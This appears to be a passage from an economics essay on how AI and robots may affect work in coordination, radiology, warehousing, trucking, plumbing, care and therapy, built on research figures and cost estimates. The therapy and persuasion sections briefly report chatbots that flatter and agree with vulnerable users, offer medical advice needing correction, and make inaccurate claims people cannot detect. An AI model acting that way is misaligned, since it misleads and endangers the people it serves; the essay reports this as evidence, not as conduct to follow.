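where c is the team's average ability to coordinate. The coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. Adding a coordinator, whose c is 0.97, raises the average to about 0.78 and the best size to seven. The two coordinators raise the whole economy's output from 165.3 to 182.0 and earn 2.41 each, nearly ten times the 0.25 that anyone gets by staying out of production.

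The formula also shows how they could lose that pay. As c approaches 1, the best firm size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker. People can't reach that point because their attention is limited and their interests differ, but copies of one AI model might, since they can pass their complete working state to one another. An AI-heavy firm could then outgrow every human one. A firm could also copy a good AI coordinator for the price of the computing power, so coordination skill would no longer be scarce.

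Current systems are far from this. Imas and colleagues cite research in which groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or checked results badly. They describe the model as a set of scenarios, not a forecast. The model fits the steady or rising demand for experienced managers they see in today's labour market, but it implies that this demand could end quite suddenly.

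### Radiology

Radiologists have faced the threat of automation for longer than most experts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Imas counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and says that 66% of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly for dictating notes and supporting diagnoses. In his account, the tools help radiologists without replacing them, handling routine pattern recognition while doctors concentrate on complex cases, patients and clinical judgement.

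The four-task example predicts this, but that doesn't explain why radiologists are still necessary. They may read difficult scans better than the software. Reading may be one task among several that depend on each other. Or hospitals may keep them because a doctor has to sign the report. The number of approved tools is also a poor measure of how much work machines do, since a tool may look for only one condition and hospitals may rarely use it.

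Cheaper readings alone could hardly keep as many radiologists in work. Suppose the radiologist's fee is a fifth of the price of a scan, and the rest pays for the scanner, the technicians and the building. If AI halves the radiologist's time per scan and the fee falls in proportion, the price drops by only 10%. With a product elasticity of 0.5, patients have about 5% more scans and hospitals need 47% fewer radiologist hours. Even with an elasticity of 2, they need 38% fewer. (Bessen's rule would be kinder, but it treats labour as the only cost.)

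Steady employment in radiology would therefore mean either that AI was saving much less than half the radiologist's time, or that doctors were ordering more scans for reasons other than price, such as an ageing population or faster results. Neither would show that human judgement is irreplaceable. The small fee protects radiologists, as it protects the engineer who checks a building's design, but only until machines are at least as reliable.

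### Who answers for the result

Being responsible can mean paying for mistakes, and a company that sells a machine can do that as well as a doctor can. Suppose a diagnostic machine makes one serious error in 10,000 cases and each error costs $1 million in damages, for an expected cost of $100 a case. If a doctor's review would catch half of the errors, it is worth $50 a case, and an insurer might well demand it. If the machine improves to one error in 100,000 cases, the same review is worth $5. Liability by itself creates demand for human experts only while the damages they prevent cover their pay.

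Better machines also take less work to test. Before an organisation lets AI work without review, experts need to assess a sample of its answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that, when the AI only narrowly beats the required standard, the number of assessments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so doubling the margin cuts the number to a quarter. By this reasoning, human checking will provide plenty of work mainly while machines are barely good enough, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect it to become the limit on growth.

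Licensing laws can require a person even when the person adds nothing. Court reporters, who certify transcripts, are the clearest example. Demand that rests on such a rule depends on politicians keeping it, however good the machines become.

Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to renew a prescription, but a state pilot lets an AI renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions.

Suppose a state went further and let an AI write new prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one afterwards for the next 400, and from then on checks a weekly sample. If each patient gets one prescription and each review takes three minutes, the first 500 patients require 25 hours of the physician's time. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions then takes one hour, whether the AI treats 200 patients that week or 20,000, because the number of cases a doctor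 must check for a given accuracy hardly depends on the total. The law could still require a physician's supervision after almost all of the physician's work had disappeared.

The case for such rules also weakens as machines improve. A rule that requires a doctor protects patients while doctors make fewer mistakes than machines, but if machines became safer and cheaper, the same rule would make care more expensive and perhaps lead to more deaths. Professions would still have a strong interest in defending the rule, and experience in doing so. Demand for experts that exists because the law requires them could therefore outlast the reason for the law by many years, though workers can't count on that, and a state or country that relaxed its rules would put pressure on others to do the same.

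Responsibility can also involve more than money. A doctor can lose a licence, explain a decision to a grieving family and feel ashamed of it, and a defendant may want a judge who has to look at them before passing sentence. Restrepo suggests that judges might keep their work in an automated economy, although their pay would not keep rising. The number of jobs this responsibility supports depends on whether people think someone can answer for a case they haven't examined. If signing off is enough, one physician can answer for thousands of patients. A legislature that disagreed could require a doctor to spend a minimum time on every case, which would protect whole working days, as New York's rule does for lifeguards.

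## Physical dexterity and work done in person

No machine on sale can find a leak behind a kitchen wall and repair it, so plumbers don't currently need a law to protect their jobs from automation. Cleaners, nursing aides and warehouse pickers have the same protection to varying degrees, but they lose it once a machine can do their work for less. Driverless taxis can already do a taxi driver's job, and some robots can do part of a warehouse worker's job, though rarely at a lower cost.

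### Why hands-on work is hard for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution: animals have been getting better at seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. As a result, people can pick up a wet glass without noticing how difficult it is.

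Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the hand movements of people washing up, so robotics companies have to collect this data themselves. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements, which would take one person about 50 years of full-time work to produce. Cameras also don't show how hard a hand is gripping or whether a glass has begun to slip, and most robots have little sense of touch.

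A machine strong enough to lift heavy boxes can also injure people, so many industrial robots work behind fences. The American company Agility Robotics designed the next version of its humanoid robot, Digit v5, to work near people, as Demaitre reports in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (2026).

Hands-on jobs require reliability over thousands of repetitions. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it still fails on nearly one job in five, and a person has to fix the problem.

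### What robots can do in late 2026

Most published tests of household work take place in simulation. RoboCasa365 is a simulated kitchen that tests robot models on 50 tasks. In July, Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% of the time, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. In September, *ZimaBlue* (2026) reported an average success rate of 78% on the simplest tasks, but 16% for searing meat and 6% for packing identical lunches. When the benchmark's maintainer retested the model in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), it succeeded in 23.6% of 1,500 attempts.

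| Simulated task | *ZimaBlue* | *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* |
|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 96% | 53% |
| Turn on the kettle | 90% | 23% |
| Move an item from counter to stove | 76% | 67% |
| Turn off the stove | 46% | 13% |
| Get the toasted bread | 28% | 0% |

Tasks with several steps are harder partly because the robot has to keep track of what it has done and where things are. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested three planning methods on seven long household tasks in simulation. The best method finished 45.3% of them. Giving the robot an accurate memory of the house at the start did not reliably help.

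Tests on real robots often show higher success rates, because the robots have practised the task in similar surroundings. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at short one-arm tasks and 72% at two-arm tasks, with ten attempts at each task. *LM-X* (2026) reports averages of 85% and 80% on two robots after training on the specific tasks, with 20 attempts each. Weaker models do much worse. *Foresight* (2026), a study of how to detect robot failures, recorded rates from 8% for a precise task with a Lego brick to 65% for arranging objects.

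These rates are far too low for a robot to help at home unsupervised, because one that fails to turn off the stove half the time is worse than no robot.

Factories get better results from robots by narrowing the job. One Chinese robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It also cut the time to handle a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. The part and its position hardly vary, whereas a household robot has to work in kitchens that are all different.

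### Humanoid robots in paid use

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like humans so that they can use stairs, shelves and tools built for people. According to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, companies shipped more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Nexithon Technologies cites a robotics company founder's estimate that about 20,000 were installed worldwide last year and that only a few thousand were working.

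The best-documented customer is the logistics company GXO. Since 2024, Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Agility lists three robots. If the tote count is current, the robots have together moved roughly 140 totes a day over two years. Agility reports about 98% accuracy while the robots are on task, but neither company says how many totes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to help. GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

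GXO has nonetheless agreed with another maker, Apptronik, to roll out up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, less than the price of one robot.

Speed is a large part of the problem. In January the Chinese maker UBTech said its Walker S2 robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). But robots can improve quickly at a single site. After half a year of adjustment, robots in a logistics centre went from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026).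 The published figures leave out the cost of the engineers' time.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility's stock-market filing makes it possible to estimate when a warehouse robot becomes cheaper than a person. According to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a Digit v5 costs a buyer about $200,000, plus $20,000 to install and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years Agility assumes it will last, the total is about $400,000.

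The robot also needs supervision, for which there are no published figures, so suppose one worker looks after ten robots. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is then

(C ÷ H + g) ÷ s,

where C is the robot's total cost, H is the number of hours it works in its life, g is the cost of supervision for each robot hour, and s is its speed relative to a person's.

Warehouse stock clerks and order fillers earned an average of $22.09 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes. An hour of private-sector transport and material-moving work costs them $35.81, of which $24.66 is wages, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At the same ratio, an order filler costs about $32 an hour, and supervision costs $3.20 per robot hour.

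| Robot's working week | Cost at human speed | Cost at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one shift) | $42 | $83 |
| 80 hours (two shifts) | $22 | $45 |
| 120 hours (three shifts) | $16 | $32 |

At human speed, the robot breaks even with the $32 worker at about 53 hours a week. At half speed, it needs about 120 hours, the full schedule Agility assumes in its own calculations. Agility says a buyer recovers the robot's price in 1.1 years, but Huxiu points out that this leaves out installation and upkeep. With those and the supervisor included, payback takes about 1.5 years at human speed and five years, the robot's whole life, at half speed.

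Renting is less favourable. Agility charges $8,500 a month for its robot. Sankar compares this with a worker costing $24 to $28 an hour and estimates that the robot matches the cost of human labour at roughly 330 hours a month. A robot working at half a person's speed would need about 660 of the 730 hours in a month, and many warehouses don't run that long, especially in quiet months.

Robots should get cheaper. Agility expects the cost of parts for its Digit robot to fall from about $150,000 to $30,000 if it builds 10,000 a year. But software and maintenance make up $180,000 of the buyer's $400,000 cost, and cheaper parts wouldn't reduce that. Even if the robot were free, each human hour's worth of work would cost $45 if it ran one shift at half speed, though only $26 if it ran two.

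In Restrepo's theory, if robots reached human speed and worked around the clock, employers would pay at most the $16 an hour in the table for human work. After benefits and payroll taxes, that leaves a wage of about $11 an hour, half what order fillers earn now. There is little sign of this so far. Output per hour in American warehousing rose by 1.3% in 2025 after falling for three years, and employment has stayed at about 1.84 million in recent months.

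### Driverless taxis and trucks

Machines have got further in driving than in any other hands-on job. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 4,000 taxis in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The service is open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that its largest fleets are in San Francisco, with more than 1,200 cars, and Los Angeles, with more than 900 (Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

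Californians took about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in September, as Hubbard reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is at most about 24 rides a day per car. The cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and Waymo employs people to help them remotely. A ride therefore costs Waymo more than the absence of a driver might suggest, but the cars have shown that they can carry passengers on ordinary streets.

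Trucks are several years behind. Aurora Innovation began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. It had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), and the freight company Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with its system. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of this year (CFi.CN, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*, 2026). Its competitor Kodiak plans to start driverless long-haul service by then. In September, Kodiak had finished 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

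Aurora wants at least 85 cents a mile from freight companies that buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system. A human driver who covers 50 miles an hour costs about 72 cents a mile at $35.81 an hour, the average cost of private-sector transport and material-moving workers. Long-haul drivers probably cost more than this average, but the subscription still saves little, if anything, on wages alone. The bigger saving comes from running the truck for more hours. American rules let a driver spend at most 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest, so a driverless truck can carry nearly twice as much freight in a day.

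Factory output will also limit how quickly driverless trucks can replace drivers. The company that installs Aurora's driverless system aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The United States has about 3 million truck drivers. If each driverless truck did the work of two drivers and production doubled every year, building enough trucks to replace all the drivers would take about 11 years.

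### Why jobs with few tasks are at more risk

Imas thinks automation puts a truck driver at greater risk than a management consultant, even though exposure scores rank the consultant far higher. The consultant analyses data, prepares slides, talks to clients and coordinates a team. If AI takes over the analysis, the consultant spends more time with clients and may become more valuable. A long-haul driver mainly drives, while other people load and unload the truck, so automating the driving removes the driver's whole wage.

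The last task that still needs a person is the one most worth automating. Driving is nearly all of a long-haul trucker's job, so companies have good reason to spend heavily on driverless trucks even though they are hard to build.

Imas makes the same argument about warehouses, where many workers only pick, pack or move pallets. Companies abroad already run "dark" warehouses, designed for machines from the start, with hardly any people in them. In warehouses and elsewhere, a company that can choose its surroundings doesn't need a robot as dexterous as a person, because it can standardise things like boxes and shelves until a simpler machine can do the work.

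The argument is sound, but long-haul drivers do more than drive. They also check the brakes, secure loads, deal with breakdowns and talk to customers at the gate. If driverless trucks run only between depots beside the motorway, human drivers still have to take the trailers through town at both ends, so some long-distance jobs would become local ones. Freight companies have to reassign all of this work before they can stop paying the long-haul driver's wage. Cheaper freight would probably lead to more shipments, but drivers would get none of the extra work on the parts of the journey that machines drive.

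### Plumbing, and bathing an elderly patient

Plumbing is almost the opposite of long-haul driving. A plumber has to work out why water is coming through a ceiling, get to a pipe that the builder hid 60 years ago, cut it in a cramped space, join a new piece, test it and explain the bill. Every house is different, and one bad joint can ruin a floor. Robots that fail most of the time when asked to fetch toast are a long way from doing a plumber's work.

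Hardly anyone would insist on a human plumber if a machine could do the repair equally well for less money. The physical difficulty of the work and licensing rules are almost all that protect plumbers' jobs. Builders could also reduce the need for plumbers by installing factory-made bathrooms with pipes that are easy to reach, though most people will still live in older houses for decades.

Bathing a frail patient is difficult because the body is soft, wet and heavy, the skin may tear, and the patient may flinch or fall. Some patients also want a familiar person to wash them, whereas plumbing customers mostly do not mind whether a human does the work. Other patients may find a machine less embarrassing. If robots became gentle and safe enough, only the preference for a human would remain as an obstacle.

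Cost would also matter more in a patient's home than in a warehouse. A bathing robot with Digit's price and upkeep would cost about $80,000 a year. If it helped one person for half an hour a day, each hour of help would cost about $440. In a nursing home where it worked eight hours every day at human speed, an hour would cost about $27, close to the $28.27 that American nursing homes pay for an hour of service work. A home robot therefore makes financial sense only if it can also cook, clean and do the laundry, which is still far off, judging by the kitchen tests.

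Most of the evidence from care robots in use comes from Japan, and it concerns machines that lift or monitor people rather than replace an aide. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate how robots affected nursing homes. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists thought was consistent with lighter work. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff in one care home try a lifting machine called Hug and give up on it within days, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents and it could lift only some of them comfortably.

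Both results are consistent with partial automation leaving plenty of work for people. They provide little evidence about the effects of a robot that could bathe a resident from start to finish, because nobody has yet used one at scale.

### If office workers arrive before the robots

Language models can already do much of the work in some offices, but robots can do very little of the work in homes. If that gap lasts, office workers who lose their jobs may look for hands-on work, which could lower pay for that work long before robots do.

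Suppose 20 million people do hands-on work and 2 million former office workers join them. Employers will hire the extra 10% only at lower pay, and how much lower depends on the elasticity of demand for their work. If the elasticity is 0.7, pay has to fall by about 13%, and if it is 1.5, by about 6%. With the lower elasticity, the 22 million workers together earn 4% less than the 20 million did before. Inelastic demand helps care workers when they ask for a rise, but it also makes their pay fall further when many more people want their jobs.

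Training requirements would make the effect uneven. Federal rules require 75 hours of training for a nursing aide, about two weeks of full-time study, while a plumber's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Aides, cleaners and warehouse workers would therefore face the new competition first. Many office workers might also put off moving into physical work, since the average construction or extraction job paid $65,360 a year in 2025, less than the $69,770 average for all American jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Some older office workers may not be physically able to do jobs that involve tasks such as lifting patients.

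The fall in pay could be smaller if AI also made people richer and they spent the money on care and home repairs, or if ageing populations needed more aides. But office workers who lose their salaries will hire fewer cleaners.

Lower pay would also slow the adoption of robots. If a warehouse worker's cost fell by 13%, from $32 to about $28 an hour, a robot at human speed would have to work 61 hours a week to break even, up from 53. A half-speed robot would need 138 hours, more than Agility expects any robot to work. The warehouse would keep its workers because they had become cheaper, and any later rise in their pay would make the robot worth buying again.

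## Emotional attunement in care, teaching and therapy

Emotional attunement is the skill of noticing another person's state and responding to it. An aide bathing a frail patient, for example, slows down if he looks frightened. Nurses, teachers, child-care workers and therapists all depend on this skill, and it is a large part of why Imas expects their jobs to last.

People may value attunement for its effects, such as a calmer patient, a child who tries the sum again, or a depression that lifts. They may also value the knowledge that somebody cares, which can matter even if nothing else changes. A machine might produce the effects without anybody caring. Restrepo asks whether anyone would still insist on a human once an AI therapist was better, which is in effect asking how much that knowledge is worth by itself.

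### Whether therapy chatbots help

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got the chatbot for eight weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and worries about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users also reported as much trust and sense of working together with Therabot as patients usually report with a therapist.

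The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, though, not with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, calls the improvement comparable to that from outpatient therapy, but that comparison relies on different patients in other studies. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 replies, some of which gave medical advice. Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, so staff intervened about once for every 23 hours of conversation, whereas a therapist would have to be present for all 23.

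Some later trials used tougher comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depression, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. If that holds up, the machine alternative to a therapist could be a general chatbot that many people already have. In another trial, university students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with an AI platform than with face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), though students in group therapy have to share the therapist's attention.

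The Swedish study *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) has the most informative design. It gave adults a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with written feedback about once a week from either a therapist or an OpenAI model. Regardless of who wrote the feedback, the researchers told half of these patients that it came from a person and half that it came from an AI, so some were told the truth and others were not. Two further groups got the course without feedback or a place on a waiting list.

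Patients improved a lot whether the feedback came from a therapist or the AI, with scores on a 0 to 68 social anxiety scale falling from about 40 to the high 20s. The estimated gap after treatment was 1.15 points in favour of human feedback, with a 95% interval from 3.6 points in favour of the AI to 5.9 points in favour of the therapists. The researchers had set 3.3 points beforehand as the largest acceptable gap, and the interval extends past it, so the trial does not establish that the AI was good enough. They stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 patients, and only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final questionnaire.

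Patients who got no feedback did about as well as those who did, which is even more awkward for therapists. The course itself may have produced most of the improvement, in which case the trial is weak evidence about the effect of attunement. However, the group without feedback had just 44 members, and only 20 of them answered at the end. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human guidance was slightly better than automated guidance at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment.

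It is unclear how long the benefits of chatbots last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after treatment, and a review in which only 16% of language-model chatbots had undergone rigorous clinical testing. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that such systems can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician is watching.

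### Who writes the more comforting reply

Machines do best at showing empathy, which many people assumed would be the hardest part of this work for them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare replies to accounts of emotional experiences. Participants found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes an analysis of whole sessions in which a chatbot scored 38.1 points and human therapists scored 40.3. The chatbot was better at showing empathy and validating feelings, but worse at the specific techniques of the therapy.

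A meta-analysis found that AI outperformed humans in short empathic messages by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, which would place a typical AI reply above roughly 71% of human ones. But a text message contains only what the writer chose to say, whereas an aide can see that a patient who says he is fine is gripping the side of the bath. Most of the human writers were also strangers to the people they answered, and the exchange was usually a single short reply. Someone who had been their friend or therapist for five years would know more and might do better.

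Flattery can also earn high ratings for warmth. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that training language models to be warmer makes them less reliable and more likely to agree with the user, particularly when the user is vulnerable. A good therapist sometimes tells patients things they do not want to hear, and would probably receive lower warmth ratings for it.

### Persuasion, and what it suggests about teaching

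Persuasion should be a good test of attunement because the persuader has to work out what somebody thinks and respond to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person discussed a policy with an AI or a human by text message and rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

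The AI's lead came from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. Under the limit, people also gave ratings about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well they felt it understood them. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

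The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donors also rated the AI as more empathetic. But most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

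These results are also relevant to teachers and tutors, who change minds by conversation too. A machine tutor can explain something in more ways, and sooner, than any person can. A teacher with 25 pupils and a five-hour day has at most 12 minutes for each of them, while a machine could attend to every child all day. Machines therefore have a clear advantage in supplying explanations, which is only part of teaching.

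However, people's sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide to what they know. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were, and people could hardly tell when a partner had made things up. A child is even less likely to notice a wrong explanation. Learning fractions also takes months of practice, which most children would rather avoid, so a lot of a teacher's attunement goes into keeping them at it. A machine tutor that explains well teaches nothing to a child who has stopped listening. Even adults who ask for computer courses drop out in large numbers, as nearly half of the Swedish patients did.

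### What it is worth to know that somebody cares

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that applied the labelling method of the art experiments to empathy. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. Those who believed that a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The advantage shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI.

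According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them. Ratings differed much more when the writer claimed to share the feeling or to care. Almost all the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) thought of AI empathy as a simulation. Most thought a chatbot could not resonate with them or care about them, because they believed this required feelings that a chatbot cannot have.

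Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. According to the science magazine Nautilus, about 40% said they would wait for the human, some for up to two years, while the other 60% preferred the AI's immediate reply. The two-year figure is hard to take literally, since comfort about a bad week is little use two years later. It is more telling that some people chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even with no reply, because they could not have been after better advice.

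Newer evidence suggests that the wording of a reply affects its ratings more than whether it is labelled as human or AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), human-written replies received an average quality rating of 3.64 when labelled as human and 3.52 when labelled as AI. AI-written replies averaged 4.02, against 3.58 for human-written ones, a gap nearly four times as large. As in Rubin and colleagues' work, the label affected ratings of shared emotion more than ratings of understanding.

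In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants picked a human or an AI before each reply, knowing that they would get what they picked. Across four studies they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, even when the replies concerned their own lives. They also thought that the AI had put in more effort, which weakens the idea that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort.

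A preference of 60 to 40 when both options are free is weak, and it may not last if one option costs much more. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found the opposite preference. Between 63% and 76% of their participants preferred to tell an AI about an emotional experience, mostly because they thought a human would judge them. But the human they could choose was a stranger in a live chat. When the researchers asked a different group whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without saying that the human would be a stranger, 82% chose a human and 25% an AI (people could choose both).

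Patients in treatment cared less than one might expect about whether a human wrote their feedback. Before the Swedish course, 74% of applicants thought it would be more credible with feedback from a human therapist, and about half of those who took part said they would prefer that. What the researchers told participants about the source of the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their bond with the writer, although many did not fully believe what they were told. When the researchers offered after the course to reveal who had really written the feedback, only about 20% wanted to know.

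In some care work, the person who values having a human carer is a relative rather than the recipient. A baby cannot know whether the nanny is fond of it, and a man with advanced dementia may mistake a machine's voice for his daughter's, but his daughter knows the difference and may be the one paying. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* makes the related point that empathy can have value even when the recipient doesn't recognise it, as when a child fails to recognise a parent's empathy. Experiments on recipients could therefore underestimate demand for human carers in child care and nursing homes, where relatives do the choosing.

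### How the preference changes with use

The same paper argues that attitudes towards AI empathy could change, and Shi and colleagues tested whether using AI changes them. They asked people whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. A language model scored the AI's conversations as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how people received the support.

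But the conversation changed what people wanted next, regardless of their earlier preference. Among people who had talked to the AI, 70% chose an AI for the future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. People who had hoped for a human but got the AI found it as supportive as people who liked AI had expected. Those who had hoped for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected.

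Shi and colleagues ran a longer trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. The change depended on what they talked about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
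|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Open-ended | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Non-personal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who chatted daily for a month may have liked chatbots more than those who gave up. The researchers also asked what people would choose but did not track whom they turned to. However, the group with non-personal topics kept chatting just as long and hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from personal conversations with a machine. Most people in every group still wanted a human at the end. Nobody knows whether a second month would have changed their preferences as much again.

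Imas assumes a lasting preference for dealing with people, but preferences that change within a month are a weak basis for forecasting decades of demand. They can also shift towards people, since a conversation with a human made people more likely to choose a human next time. Later demand may therefore depend heavily on whether people first meet a human or a machine. A health insurer that sent every new patient to a chatbot would save money on the first sessions and probably also reduce the number of patients who later asked for a person.

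### Whether machines take therapists' patients

Chatbots already provide a lot of emotional support. According to figures cited by Shi and colleagues, around 25% of people use AI for it, companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have tens of millions of monthly users, and about 3% of conversations with general chatbots involve emotional support. Many people came across this support while using a chatbot for something else.

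It is harder to say how much AI support replaces human help. Shi and colleagues cite research finding that people who use AI for support often have no access to human support. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were not receiving any other treatment. This is consistent with AI filling a gap, but the trial recruited through advertisements, which people who already have a therapist are less likely to answer.

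Jacobson says that the United States has on average 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available mental-health provider. If a therapist can treat 100 people a year, chatbots could take on the other 1,500 without taking any patients from therapists. Some of the 1,500 might even find that talking helped and then look for a human therapist. But many of the 1,600 would not look for a therapist or could not pay for one. Therapists lose work when chatbots attract patients who would otherwise have paid them, and there are far fewer than 1,600 of those per therapist.

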